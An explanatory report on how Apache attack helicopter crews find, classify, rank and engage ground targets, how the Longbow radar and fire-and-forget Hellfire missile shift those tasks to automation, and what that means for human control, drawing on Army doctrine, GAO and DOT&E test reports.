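# Target recognition, target ranking and human control in attack helicopter weapon systems

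## How does an attack helicopter crew get from a sighting to a shot?

An attack helicopter carries guns, rockets and guided missiles instead of passengers or freight, for use mainly against targets on the ground. The best known is the American AH-64 Apache, which has two engines and two seats, one behind the other. The U.S. Army field manual *Attack Helicopter Operations* (1997) gives the primary mission of an attack helicopter battalion as destroying enemy tanks and other mechanised forces. *Attack Reconnaissance Helicopter Operations* (2007) later replaced that manual.

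Attack helicopters have never been used only to kill tanks. The American officer Douglas Lindsay (2015), in *US Army Attack Aviation in a Decisive Action Environment*, traces how their work came to include reconnaissance, escort, direct fire in support of infantry and attacks deep behind the enemy's front. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, he writes, attack crews flew almost exclusively in pairs, in support of ground units of battalion size or smaller. This kind of work made it harder to tell targets from civilians. A column of tanks beyond the front line probably has few civilians in it, while a pickup truck outside a village could belong to fighters or civilians. As early as 1997, the U.S. Army expected its crews to meet a "less distinguishable enemy" when they supported troops in towns.

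### The crew and its commanders

In the Apache, the gunner normally sits in front and the pilot behind. Both seats have flight controls, so either crew member can fly the aircraft. The pilot flies, keeps the aircraft behind cover and watches for threats. The gunner operates the target acquisition and designation sight and usually fires the missiles. The sight is a turret in the nose that holds a magnifying camera, a thermal imager and a laser.

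Apaches seldom fight alone. The smallest usual formation in the U.S. Army's general aviation manual, *Army Aviation* (2020), is a team of two. Eight aircraft make up a company and three companies make up a battalion, which belongs to an aviation brigade that supports a division. One of the aviators, the air mission commander, leads the team in flight. The ground commander is also important, and commands the ground force that the helicopters support or in whose area they fire. The U.S. Army wrote in 1997 that the commander of the whole force decides where the helicopters will fight, with advice from the helicopter battalion's commander, who then decides how they will fight.

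### One engagement with a laser-guided missile

Suppose two Apaches without radar, each carrying laser-guided Hellfire missiles, come to help an infantry battalion. The battalion's scouts have encountered enemy vehicles along a tree line about four kilometres from the helicopters.

The search starts when the commander of the scouts radios a call for fire, a standard message containing the minimum an aircrew needs to know before it can help. Each pilot then raises the aircraft behind a ridge until the sight in the nose clears the crest, and each gunner sweeps a thermal camera along the trees. The camera gives the gunner a magnified but narrow view of the woodland edge, while the pilot sees the whole valley in less detail.

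Detection is noticing that something is there, such as a warm patch on a thermal image, without yet knowing what it is. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later because the crew can't assess an object nobody has noticed. Missing a tank lets it escape, but missing civilians near a tank the gunner has found is much worse, because they could be hit if the crew fires at it.

The gunner zooms in and sees a hull, a turret and a long barrel, so the object is a tank rather than a lorry. Assigning an object to a type in this way is called classification. The picture alone is enough for this if the object is close and the weather is clear.

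The image in the sight may well not show whose tank it is. Identification means establishing whether an object is hostile, friendly or civilian, and most of the evidence for that comes from outside the sight. The direction of the tank's gun and the vehicles around it help a little. Crews learn more from the voice radio net of the unit they support and from Blue Force Tracker, a system that plots the reported positions of friendly forces on a map. The U.S. Army relies on both to reduce fratricide, the killing of one's own side. However, the map shows no civilians and only those friendly units that have a working transmitter, so a tank missing from it is not necessarily hostile.

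By now the gunners have found three more vehicles, and the team has to rank them. The air mission commander and the two gunners agree on who will shoot at which vehicle, and in what order. They would probably put an anti-aircraft vehicle ahead of a tank, because it is better able to shoot them down.

The crew then needs permission to fire. Under the 2020 doctrine, who gives it depends on whether friendly ground troops are in direct contact with the enemy force under attack. In this example they are, so the ground commander controls where the helicopters' fire goes. That commander may not be able to see the tank, but can contribute knowledge of where the battalion's own troops are. If no friendly troops were in contact, the air mission commander would control the fire, within an area that a higher headquarters had assigned.

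The pilot turns the helicopter towards the target. The gunner puts the laser on the tank, checks the range and pulls the trigger.

After firing, the gunner guides the missile by pointing a laser at the tank. The laser's coded infrared pulses scatter off the armour, and a seeker in the missile's nose detects the reflections and steers towards them. The gunner has to keep the laser spot on the tank until impact, despite dust, smoke and the tank's movements. This is a burden, but it matters for human control because the gunner is still looking at the target while the missile is in the air and can still change the outcome. If the gunner sees a friendly marking, or a bus coming up the road, they can move the spot on to empty ground, and the missile will follow it if enough of the flight remains.

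Afterwards the air mission commander reports the damage to the ground commander and recommends a second attack, another task or an end to the mission.

### What automation took over, and why

The military case for automation begins with that last stage of laser guidance. Lockheed Martin's *Unmatched Force-Multiplier* (2025) describes the Cold War Apache's laser as able to deal with only one target at a time, weather permitting, and having to stay on that target until the missile hit. The company builds the Apache's radar jointly with Northrop Grumman, so it has a commercial interest in promoting the radar, but its criticism of the laser is sound. Its statement that lasers "detect" threats is imprecise, because the gunner detected them through the sight, and the laser measured the range and marked the target.

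If a missile flies for twenty seconds and the gunner needs five more to move the laser to the next vehicle, attacking four vehicles one after another would keep the helicopter above the ridge for about a minute and a half, in view of the people it is shooting at. These times are round numbers for illustration, not test data.

A second aircraft or a soldier on the ground can keep the laser on the target while the shooter stays hidden. A gunner can also launch a second missile before the first lands, then move the laser to the second target once the first is hit. But someone must still keep each target in view until a missile hits it, and each laser can mark only one target at a time.

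To solve this, the Army adopted a fire-control radar, the Longbow, and a fire-and-forget missile. The radar is mounted above the rotor so that it can scan over a ridge while the rest of the helicopter stays behind it. The missile guides itself after launch. Together they redistributed the work as follows.

| Step | Laser-guided missile, no radar | Fire-control radar and fire-and-forget missile |
|---|---|---|
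| Search | Gunner and pilot, by sight and by eye | Radar, within a sector that the crew choose |
| Detect | Gunner | Radar |
| Classify | Gunner | Radar |
| Identify | Gunner, with help from the radio and the map | Still the crew's task |
| Rank | Gunners and air mission commander | Radar proposes an order |
| Give permission | Ground commander or air mission commander | No change |
| Fire | Gunner | Still a member of the crew |
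| Guide to impact | Gunner, with the laser | Missile |

The official descriptions fit this division. The U.S. Army says the radar detects, classifies and prioritises targets, and Lockheed Martin gives much the same list, adding search and location. Neither list includes identification, permission or the decision to fire.

However, the Army also presents the radar's ability to do these things "without visual line of sight or in limited visibility" as a strength. A crew that fires through fog at an object only the radar has detected still has the formal task of identifying it, but may have no picture of the object to identify it from.

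### A correct label can still be the wrong target

Both the Russian and the Ukrainian armies use the T-72, a Soviet-designed tank. A machine that labels one of them "tank", or even "T-72", has classified it correctly, but neither label shows which army the crew belongs to. Better recognition technology makes classification finer and more reliable, but that does not lead to identification, because the two armies' T-72s cannot be told apart by shape.

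The U.S. Army recognises a similar problem in its guidance on meeting other aircraft in flight. It calls it dangerous to identify an aircraft entirely by its physical characteristics, and wants crews to judge how it is manoeuvring as well. The parallel with ground targets is imperfect because the Army also wants crews to treat every aircraft as hostile until they have positively identified it. That presumption is sensible when a crew is trying not to be shot down, but it would be a terrible basis for deciding whether to fire at vehicles on a road.

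These terms are also used inconsistently. Some army gunnery doctrine puts identification before classification, and uses "classification" for sorting targets by how dangerous they are. The Apache can carry a receiver that, in the Army's wording, "identifies" radar transmitters by comparing their signals with signatures chosen in advance. Under the definitions above, this is classification, because two opposing armies may own the same model of radar. When a manufacturer or a ministry claims that a system identifies targets, it may mean only that the system classifies them.

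### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Debates about automated weapons commonly use three phrases for the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks a target only after a person approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, and no one can approve or stop its attacks.

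Both columns of the table describe a human in the loop, because in both a crew member has to fire at the target. The gunner with the laser stays involved until impact, but the crew with the fire-and-forget missile makes its last decision at launch.

The phrases are much less useful for describing the earlier steps. They classify weapons by who approves an attack and who can stop it, which gives little information about who searched the tree line or who ranked one vehicle first. A gunner who found a tank, studied it and checked it against the map is in the loop, but so is a gunner who accepted the first entry on a radar's list. It seems odd for a scheme that describes human control to put both in the same category.

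Even if the machine determines what the crew notice and in what order, the person who fires still formally makes the most important decisions, which are whether the object is an enemy, whether anyone else is near it, and whether to shoot at all. How much control this gives them in practice depends on how much time the crew have, whether they can see the target for themselves, and whether they know anything about it that did not come from the radar.

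## How does a helicopter's radar find, classify and rank targets?

The Longbow radar on an Apache transmits radio pulses and turns the echoes into a list of probable vehicles and aircraft, with the most important at the top. *AH-64 Apache* (U.S. Army, 1997), a plan for bringing the AH-64D model into service, describes the radar in some detail. The Army completed the plan about eight months before the first unit was due to get the aircraft, so it records what the Army expected of the radar, not how the radar performed in service. Most other public descriptions come from Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which sell the radar.

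Many Apaches don't carry the radar. GAO's *Longbow Apache Fire Control Radar* (1997), a letter from the US Congress's audit office to the Secretary of Defense, reported that the Army planned to modernise 758 Apaches and fit the radar to 227 of them. The auditors were worried about cost and readiness because a radar in the second production batch would cost 6.5 million dollars, twice what the Army had planned, and the first batch's ten transmitters had failed their initial cold-weather tests. In a typical battalion, nine aircraft would have the radar and fifteen would not. Crews without it could still fire the radar-guided missile at a target that another aircraft's radar had found and ranked, using the position that aircraft sent them.

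### Above the rotor

The antenna and transmitter sit in a dome on top of the rotor mast, so the radar can scan over a ridge while the rest of the helicopter stays hidden. Lockheed Martin calls this a significant tactical advantage.

A second device, the radar frequency interferometer, is also mounted above the rotor. This receiver transmits nothing. It picks up the signals of other radars from every direction, matches them against a stored library and gives the bearing of each. It can then direct the Longbow to search a narrow strip along that bearing, which the Army calls a "mini-search", and point the camera sight the same way. If the Longbow has an echo on the same bearing, the system attaches the receiver's label to that echo. A bearing doesn't give distance, so if two vehicles stood one behind the other, the label could in principle go to the wrong one.

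The position above the rotor also has a drawback that the makers do not discuss. The camera sight is in the nose, a few metres below the dome, and the U.S. Army uses it for positive identification. The radar finds and ranks the targets, the sight turns to the one at the top of the list, and the gunner looks at it. When only the dome is above the ridge, however, the ridge blocks the camera's view, even on a clear day. To see the target themselves, the crew have to climb, which gives up the concealment that justified putting the radar on the mast.

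### What one scan covers

The crew choose the radar's search mode. On the AH-64D, the ground targeting mode searches for vehicles and aircraft, while the air targeting mode searches only for helicopters and aeroplanes. A terrain profiling mode warns the pilot of obstacles in bad weather, and a fourth mode tests the radar. Only the air mode covers a full 360 degrees, so a crew looking for tanks must first choose a direction. Both crew members can operate the radar. The Army's plan suggests that the pilot might use it to search for aircraft while the gunner searches the ground with the camera.

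Lockheed Martin's *Longbow* (2007), a sales brochure, places the radar in the Ka band, which covers radio frequencies of roughly 27 to 40 gigahertz. The waves are about nine millimetres long, so they can pass through smoke, dust and fog that would block a camera's view, although heavy rain weakens them. They are also short enough for a small antenna to form a narrow beam, because a beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. An antenna one metre across (a round figure, not the Longbow's published size) would give a beam of 0.009 radians, or half a degree, which is about 70 metres wide at eight kilometres. With the three-centimetre waves that many fighter aircraft use, the same antenna would give a beam about 240 metres wide at that distance.

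Seventy metres is still ten times the length of a tank's hull, so the beam alone cannot show a vehicle's outline. A radar can resolve distance much more finely by timing each echo. The smallest difference in distance it can resolve is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in the pulse. A bandwidth of 150 megahertz would give a resolution of one metre, but the makers do not publish the Longbow's bandwidth.

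The brochure gives the radar a range of eight kilometres, the same as the maximum range of its missile. The makers' joint venture later announced that an updated radar with twice the detection range had completed an Army test on the newer AH-64E (ASDNews, 2019). The update also added a maritime mode, a mode that follows a single target continuously, and 360-degree surveillance. Northrop Grumman's current product page, *AN/APG-78 Longbow Fire Control Radar*, gives the new range as 16 kilometres and describes the surveillance as covering land, air and sea. Susan Bruce, a vice president of the joint venture, said the new software had achieved all this "without any hardware changes" (Shephard Media, *Modernised Longbow FCR follow-on demo complete*).

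That claim is impressive because the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance. A tank at 16 kilometres returns one sixteenth of the echo it returns at eight. With the same transmitter and antenna, the software has to make up the difference, probably by adding up more echoes from each direction before deciding that something is there. The claim concerns detection, and neither the announcement nor the product page gives a range for classification. An echo can be strong enough to show that an object exists but too weak to show its type.

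Northrop Grumman says the doubled range gives four times the "detection volume". The factor of four is correct for area, which is the more natural measure for a search over the ground. A 90-degree sector covers about 50 square kilometres out to eight kilometres, and about 200 out to sixteen. If vehicles were spread evenly over the land, a radar that used to detect 40 of them would now detect 160.

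### Separating tanks from lorries

The Longbow's makers say that it classifies targets but have not said how. The two main kinds of radar evidence for classifying a target are its movement and its shape, and the Longbow's software very probably uses both.

Movement changes the frequency of an echo, which is called the Doppler effect. The shift equals twice the object's speed towards the radar, divided by the wavelength. At a wavelength of nine millimetres, a vehicle approaching at 10 metres per second shifts the frequency by about 2,200 hertz. The ground causes no such shift, so a moving vehicle stands out from the fields around it even if its echo is weak.

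The parts of a vehicle also move at different speeds. The lower run of a moving tank's track is still against the ground, while the upper run moves forward at twice the speed of the hull. The tank's echo therefore spreads across frequency shifts from zero to about 4,400 hertz, with a peak in the middle from the hull. A lorry's wheels produce a similar but fainter spread, because rubber tyres reflect much less than steel track links. Helicopters are easier still to recognise, because their rotor tips move at around 200 metres per second and produce shifts of tens of thousands of hertz even in a motionless hover.

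Older Army ground radars used the same effect, but their operators listened to the echo as a sound and learned to distinguish soldiers on foot, light wheeled vehicles, heavy wheeled vehicles and tracked vehicles by ear. On the Longbow, software classifies the target, and the crew receive the result without hearing the echo.

A parked vehicle gives no Doppler shift, so the radar has to classify it by shape. If the radar can resolve distances of about a metre, a tank seven metres long produces a short row of stronger and weaker echoes from the front plate, the turret and the engine deck. Software can compare this row with stored examples. Flat metal surfaces that meet at right angles also return unusually strong echoes, which helps to distinguish machines from trees and rocks. However, the row of echoes changes whenever the vehicle turns, and netting, a wall or a neighbouring vehicle can also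 change it. Parked vehicles should therefore be harder to classify than moving ones. Tests are needed to establish how often such systems get the type wrong.

Published accounts of the AH-64D usually list the target classes as tracked vehicles, wheeled vehicles, air-defence vehicles, helicopters and aeroplanes, plus a category for objects the software cannot classify. The crew's screen shows each object as a symbol for its class. The makers' product page and brochure do not list the classes.

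These groups are very broad. "Wheeled" would cover an army fuel lorry, a bus and an ambulance, and "tracked" would cover a tank and, presumably, a bulldozer. Air-defence vehicles, which most commanders would want to rank first, may well be among the hardest to recognise, because armies often build anti-aircraft guns and missile launchers on the same hulls as their other armoured vehicles. The receiver above the Apache's rotor can recognise the signal from such a vehicle's radar, but if that radar is off, the Longbow has to rely on the shape of whatever stands on top of the hull.

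### 256, 128 and 16

Northrop Grumman says the radar can detect, locate and classify up to 256 moving and stationary targets at once, and that the system then ranks the top 16. The 256-target figure may apply to both the AH-64D and the AH-64E, though the company does not say so directly. Its product page covers both models and lists the doubled range and the maritime mode, but not the 256-target figure, as additions for the AH-64E.

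Older accounts of the AH-64D give 128 targets, a number that is harder to interpret. GAO's 1997 letter and the 2007 brochure describe the same functions but give no count. The 128 may have been the limit of earlier software, or of what the screen could show rather than what the radar could process. The two figures therefore don't establish a measured improvement from one model to the next. The 16 is less uncertain because it appears with both the older and the newer total. An Apache with missiles on all four launchers carries 16, which would explain the length of the list, though the makers give no reason for it.

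All these numbers are manufacturers' claims about capacity. A system that can store 256 targets may detect far fewer in a real valley, and some of those may be false targets, such as sheds.

The U.S. Army lists "All Targets Displayed on Tactical Situation Display" among the radar's benefits. The crew also see routes, map graphics and intelligence about the enemy on this screen. By that description, a target outside the top 16 loses its place in the queue but stays on the screen.

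The gunner can also point the camera sight at a radar symbol and, if the terrain allows, look at the object. The missile accepts targets from the camera sight as well as the radar, so the gunner can attack something that the radar ranked low or missed. The crew can also point the radar where the camera is looking and search that narrow area quickly, which produces a new list from fewer objects. The gunner can overlay the radar's symbols on the camera picture to see which gap in the trees each symbol corresponds to.

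The crew needs time and a reason to look before they can do all of this. Northrop Grumman says the 16 are for the crew's "immediate evaluation" and, if they want, for attack. The crew gets no such prompt to evaluate the other 240 possible symbols. The doubled range adds to the problem, because a list of 16 covers 40 per cent of 40 returns but only ten per cent of 160.

### One radar picture, two lists

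Suppose an Apache's radar scans a valley and produces 40 returns. This example and its two ranking rules are invented. The radar classifies five objects as air-defence vehicles, 14 as tracked vehicles and 21 as wheeled vehicles. Four of the tracked vehicles and nine of the wheeled ones are moving. All five air-defence vehicles are parked, as are the three tracked vehicles nearest the helicopter.

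One possible rule ranks air defences first, then tracked vehicles, then wheeled vehicles, with the nearest first within each class. The five air-defence vehicles take the top places and the nearest 11 tracked vehicles fill the rest. The other three tracked vehicles and all 21 wheeled vehicles are left off the list.

Another rule ranks moving objects ahead of parked ones, again with the nearest first and regardless of class. All 13 moving vehicles go on the list, which leaves three places for the nearest parked objects. In this valley, those are two tracked vehicles and one air-defence vehicle.

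| Class | Returns | In the 16 with air defences first | In the 16 with moving vehicles first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Tracked | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| Wheeled | 21 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 16 | 16 |

Suppose the helicopter has eight missiles and the crew work down the list from the top. If the list ranks air defences first, they attack the five air-defence vehicles and the three nearest tracked vehicles. If it ranks moving vehicles first, they attack the eight nearest movers, say two tracked vehicles and six wheeled ones. The two sets of targets have no vehicle in common, although the radar, the valley, the classifications and the crew's willingness to follow the list are the same in both cases.

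Both rules are defensible. Putting air defences first protects the helicopter. Putting moving vehicles first makes sense because they may be about to reach friendly troops or escape, while parked ones will probably still be there in ten minutes. But the rules expose different people to danger. Almost all civilian vehicles have wheels, and those carrying people somewhere are moving. A bus in the valley would be left off the list under the air-defence rule but might be near the top under the rule for moving vehicles.

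Ranking can also magnify a mistake in classification. If the software labels a parked lorry as an air-defence vehicle, the air-defence rule moves it from below 19th place into the top six, ahead of every tank in the valley. The other rule ignores class, so the same mistake matters much less.

### Who writes the rule?

Someone has to decide that an anti-aircraft gun is a higher-priority target than a tank. In the engagement without radar, the gunners and the air mission commander decided this on the spot for the particular vehicles in front of them. The Longbow system instead ranks targets by a rule set before the radar completes its scan.

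Neither Northrop Grumman's product page nor the 2007 brochure explains what the ranking rule depends on, who sets or approves it, or whether a crew can alter it in flight. The Army has replaced its older training manual, *TC 1-251 Aircrew Training Manual Attack Helicopter AH-64D*, with one that it does not release to the public. It is quite possible that crews can switch between several ranking schemes from the cockpit, which would be a sensible feature, but the makers' public descriptions neither confirm this nor rule it out.

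The Army discloses more about other things that people prepare before take-off. Planners load a data cartridge with routes, known targets, enemy positions and the locations of friendly forces, and the crew plug it into the aircraft. The Army's list of the cartridge's contents does not mention a ranking rule, although it ends with "other functions", which could include one. The library of enemy radar signals is also programmable, so somebody chooses which transmitters count as threats.

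In the air, the crew have at least indirect control over the list. They decide where to point the radar, which mode to use and when to scan again, and each choice changes which objects are considered for the 16 places. They can also ignore the order. They can do all this without knowing the ranking rule, but a crew that doesn't know it will find it hard to judge when the order is bad.

Whatever the cockpit allows, engineers and the Army make the main decision about how to rank targets before the mission. Even if a crew could choose between two ranking schemes, engineers would have written both and the Army would have accepted them, perhaps years earlier and with a different enemy in mind. The people who judged which targets deserve to be hit first did so without seeing the situation the crew faces.

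That judgement should also match the commander's priorities, but it may not. US field artillery doctrine, published on GovInfo, treats targeting as a command responsibility that follows from the commander's intent. Staffs list the enemy assets whose loss would help the plan most. This is called the high-payoff target list, a term that appears in the U.S. Army's 2007 manual for attack helicopters. A commander might put bridge-laying vehicles at the top because the enemy has to cross a river. If the radar's most specific label for such a vehicle is "tracked", it can't distinguish a bridge-layer from a tank. A ranking rule can't be more precise than the classes it sorts, so the crew have to identify the bridge-layer by looking.

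### Radars on other attack helicopters

Lockheed Martin calls the Longbow the world's only fire-control radar on an attack helicopter, and the headline of its article makes that claim without conditions. In the text, the sentence making the claim adds that a long-standing joint venture designs, builds and supports the radar. If that were part of the claim, the claim would be true but uninteresting.

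Russia's Ka-52 attack helicopter reportedly carries an Arbalet radar in its nose, which searches for ground targets and helps with navigation. The Russian Mi-28N's design is much closer to the Apache's, with its N025 radar in a ball above the rotor. Many Mi-28Ns entered Russian service without the radar, but some later and exported aircraft have the ball. The trade press has also described the domes above the rotors of Chinese Z-10 and Z-19 helicopters as millimetre-wave radars.

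A fire-control radar finds targets and passes their positions to a weapon. If the reports about the Ka-52 are even roughly right, its radar meets that definition, and the makers' claim is false as worded. These reports rest largely on Russian manufacturers' descriptions and on photographs, which can show a dome but not how well the radar inside it works. There is no comparable public record of tests, and no good evidence on whether the Russian radars classify and rank targets automatically or leave that to the crew.

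The two Russian helicopters' usual anti-tank missiles, Ataka and Vikhr, need guidance from the helicopter until they hit, by radio command or laser beam. The Apache's Longbow radar instead passes targets to a missile with its own radar seeker, and the Apache has carried this combination for more than 25 years. Lockheed Martin says more than 550 of the radars have been delivered.

The U.S. Army planned to go further with the RAH-66 Comanche, an armed reconnaissance helicopter that Boeing and Sikorsky developed. Its software was to search thermal camera images and mark likely targets by class. The helicopter would rise briefly above cover, sweep the camera across the scene and drop back, so the crew could study the marked images while hidden. About a third of the fleet was also to carry a smaller version of the Longbow radar. The Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, after two prototypes had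 flown.

The Comanche's method would have made it easier for the crew to identify targets while staying hidden, because they could have examined a stored picture of each candidate from behind the ridge. But the picture would have been some seconds old, and vehicles or people could have moved in the meantime. The helicopter never entered service, so nobody found out how well crews would have judged targets this way.

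## What does a fire-and-forget missile decide after launch?

A radar-guided missile relies on information that is several seconds old. The Apache's radar measures a vehicle's position and movement, the crew fire, and the missile may arrive half a minute later. The crew cannot steer or recall a Longbow Hellfire in that time. What the missile decides in flight depends mainly on whether its seeker found the vehicle before launch.

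### From handover to impact

The Longbow Hellfire, or AGM-114L, has a small radar in its nose where other Hellfire versions have a laser seeker. The U.S. Army's *Longbow Hellfire* (2005) lists its weight as 108 pounds (49 kilograms) and its range as 0.5 to 8 kilometres. The missile's radar uses the same Ka band as the radar above the rotor, so it also works through smoke and fog. The two radars use the same amplifier modules, according to the journalist Norris (1995), whose *Flight International* article draws heavily on the Apache's manufacturer.

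An engagement starts with the handover, in which the helicopter sends the missile the target's position and velocity. It also sends its own position, heading and motion, so that the missile and helicopter measure from the same starting point. A one-degree error in the missile's measured heading at launch would point its sensor about 140 metres to one side of a target eight kilometres away.

According to the U.S. Army's plan for the AH-64D, the Longbow radar can give one missile both a primary and a secondary target, while the gunner's sight or another aircraft can give it only one. The plan does not explain what the secondary target is for. Presumably the missile attacks it if the seeker can't find the primary one. If so, a crew firing one missile has accepted two possible targets.

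After launch the missile flies on inertial guidance, using gyroscopes and accelerometers to track its own movement. It does not need to sense the target during this stage. Later its radar takes over and steers it towards the target vehicle's echo. The helicopter can drop behind cover as soon as it has fired.

This makes the attack very fast. In *LONGBOW, COMANCHE, and the Aviation Restructure Initiative*, a 1994 study written at an Army staff college, Major Richard Stockhausen estimated that one AH-64D could engage up to 16 targets in a minute, compared with one or two for the older, laser-only AH-64A. He also wrote that the radar ranks targets by a scheme the crew selects beforehand. If the fielded aircraft works that way, crews have some say in how targets are ranked.

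### Locking on before launch and after it

With lock-on before launch, the seeker finds and tracks the target while the missile is still on the launcher. The Army's plan assigns this mode to moving vehicles and to stationary ones at short range. Because the crew have already chosen a particular object and the seeker is tracking it, the missile mostly just steers after launch.

With lock-on after launch, the missile is fired before it has sensed the target. The Army intended this mode for stationary vehicles at long range. *Missile Development Trade Studies to Accomplish Long Range Engagements*, a paper from about 2000 by Lockheed Martin engineers St. John and Hester, uses a modified simulation of the Longbow missile and describes the sequence. The missile flies towards the target's expected position. Once that area is within the seeker's range, the seeker searches it and picks up a target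 automatically.

The area it has to search is what the engineers call the "error basket". Several errors add up to make the basket larger:

- the first sensor measures the target's position and speed imperfectly
- the missile and the helicopter disagree slightly about direction
- the missile's estimate of its own position drifts during flight
- the target speeds up, slows down or turns.

In the simulations, the missile's own drift had little effect, but the target's movement mattered a great deal because the effect of a velocity error grows with time. Every kilometre of flight before the seeker takes over adds about five seconds. For shots from eight kilometres that used radar data, the error in distance was tens of metres against a stationary vehicle and hundreds against a moving one when the seeker could only find targets at short range. The error is smaller for stationary vehicles partly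 because the modelled radar treats anything below a threshold speed as stationary.

A crew that fires in this mode has chosen a predicted place and a type of target. St. John and Hester write that such attacks typically involve a known set of targets, meaning military vehicles. The seeker's software searches for an echo that fits, and if two objects near the predicted place fit equally well, the software determines which one the missile hits. This makes no difference when the target is a lone tank on a hillside, but it could determine who is killed when an army lorry is parked among civilian ones in a village.

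The engineers list the situations in which lock-on after launch is preferable. One is when there are many targets and the rules of engagement do not require anyone to confirm a target before launch. That condition matters because the method suits a battlefield where the crew would be willing to destroy any vehicle the seeker might find.

Stockhausen writes that commanders can mark areas where the radar blocks the use of radar-guided missiles unless the crew manually override the restriction. This could protect friendly troops whose positions the commander knows. But he describes a check before launch and does not suggest that the missile stores the boundary, so a missile aimed just outside such an area might still find its target inside. He also warns that the radar's speed could make fratricide more likely if friendly locations are not known precisely.

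### The 1995 operational test

The Army compared the new AH-64D helicopter with the older AH-64A in early 1995. The main public account is *AH-64D Longbow Apache* (fiscal year 1997) by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests and reports on them to Congress. According to the report, crews first fired missiles at China Lake, California, in January and February. The AH-64D found and hit targets through smoke and other obscuration that stopped the AH-64A from attacking at all.

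In March the test moved to Fort Hunter Liggett, also in California, for mock battles. A company of AH-64Ds and a company of AH-64As flew missions against a battalion-sized enemy force with strong air defences. A computer system scored the simulated shots in real time and removed whatever they would have destroyed. DOT&E found the AH-64D force significantly more lethal and survivable than the AH-64A force, and judged the AH-64D substantially more effective overall. The AH-64D met its reliability requirements but fell short of the Army's objectives for wartime availability.

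DOT&E's summaries give no numbers for the mock battles, but Norris reports that the enemy "destroyed" some 30 AH-64As and only five AH-64Ds, and that the helicopters with radar destroyed more than four and a half times as many targets. If both figures cover the same missions, the AH-64Ds destroyed about 27 times as many targets for each helicopter lost. The exact ratio deserves some caution because these were initial results in an article that relied on the manufacturer. DOT&E independently reached the same conclusion, however, so the direction of the result is reliable.

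Norris also reports that crews could go from raising the radar above cover to firing in less than 30 seconds, which leaves very little time to examine what the radar has detected.

During the mock battles, crews frequently overrode the Apache's software and fired from behind cover with lock-on before launch inhibited, which the testers had not planned for. The software normally selects the lock-on mode, and for a moving vehicle it would choose lock-on before launch, which requires the missile's seeker to have a view of the target. Because the missiles hang under the helicopter's short wings, several metres below the radar dome, the pilot has to bring most of the aircraft above the ridge to give the seeker that view. When crews fired from behind cover instead, the missile had to find its target in flight.

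DOT&E called the technique powerful because it greatly improved the helicopter's chances of survival, and later noted that crews came to prefer it only once they faced realistic air defences. To make themselves harder to kill, the crews used their override to give up a seeker already locked on to a particular vehicle for one that would search for it on arrival. This gave the machine more to do, even though people usually treat a crew's ability to override a machine as evidence of human control.

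No one had yet tested this method with live missiles. That weakens the mock battles as evidence about lethality, because the scoring system had to assume some chance of a hit for each shot from behind cover. If the assumed chance was too high, so was the AH-64D's score. This problem probably affects its measured survival advantage less, though a helicopter also survives by destroying the air defences that would have shot at it.

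### Eight shots, suspended at the fourth

The Pentagon approved full production of the aircraft and radar in October 1995 and required the Army to test the crews' technique, ending with missile firings at moving targets. DOT&E's *Longbow Hellfire* (fiscal year 1997) describes an early shot, fired from a stand at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida on 19 June 1997 at a moving tank about 6,000 metres away. The testers waited 17 seconds between handing over the target and firing, and the missile hit. By the engineers' rule of five seconds per kilometre, the flight would have taken about 30 seconds more.

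The Army approved full production of the missile that November, before most of the follow-on test had taken place. DOT&E's *Longbow Hellfire* for the following year describes the test. The Army first ran digital simulations of the missile's flight and search, varying the range to the target and the delay before firing using values observed in the 1995 battles. It also connected real guidance sections to a simulator and carried the seeker on a slow aircraft to record what it sensed. It used the results to choose a few informative cases for live firing, then compared those shots with the predictions. This design is sensible because the Army could simulate thousands of shots but could afford to fire only a few.

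DOT&E's *Longbow Apache* (fiscal year 1999) reports that the Army suspended the live firings at shot four of eight because the software was registering a high number of unexplained false returns, or echoes, on possible targets. This is a serious fault in a missile that has to find its own target, since a false return could draw it away from the tank and towards something else. DOT&E said that simulations and seeker flights alone would not have revealed the problem.

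The Army planned to correct the software, repeat the conditions of the fourth shot and then fire the remaining four. The 1999 report does not establish whether the correction worked.

The test did identify what governs success when the missile locks on after launch. There were four main factors:

- the range to the target
- the delay between locating it and firing
- its radial velocity, meaning its speed directly towards or away from the missile
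- how well the software rejects background clutter when it searches for faster targets at longer ranges.

The Doppler shift depends on the target's radial velocity. A vehicle driving straight at the missile at 10 metres per second has a radial velocity of 10 metres per second. This falls to five if its course is 60 degrees off that line, and to zero if it drives straight across. The same vehicle at the same speed can therefore be easy or hard to find, depending on its direction.

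In 1998, DOT&E wrote that the results so far had not changed its view that the Longbow Apache was effective, and that the Army expected to review its tactics because of them. Later evidence is sparse. Aviation Week reported that when Japan evaluated its own Longbow Apaches, every Hellfire fired at stationary tanks, which are easier targets than moving ones, hit.

### How many other vehicles could be there?

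A rough calculation shows why the delay matters. Suppose a vehicle can move at up to 10 metres per second in an unknown direction. Thirty seconds after the last radar fix, it could be anywhere within 300 metres of where it was, an area of 0.28 square kilometres. If there are 10 other vehicles per square kilometre, that area contains about three of them on average. After 60 seconds, the radius has doubled, so the area has quadrupled and contains about 11.

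These figures are an upper bound, because the radar measures the vehicle's velocity and the missile uses it to predict where the vehicle will be. If the measured velocity is wrong by at most two metres per second and the driver keeps a steady course, the vehicle will be within 60 metres of the predicted point after 30 seconds, and the missile will have far less ground to search.

| Time since last fix | What is known | Radius | Area | Other vehicles inside |
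|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Top speed only | 300 m | 0.28 km² | 3 |
| 60 seconds | Top speed only | 600 m | 1.13 km² | 11 |
| 30 seconds | Velocity, to within 2 m/s | 60 m | 0.01 km² | 0.1 |
| 60 seconds | Velocity, to within 2 m/s | 120 m | 0.05 km² | 0.5 |

The speeds, errors and vehicle density are all invented. St. John and Hester note that a radar measures speed towards or away from it very accurately but is worse than a camera at measuring sideways movement, so the real area of error would be longer across the line of sight than along it.

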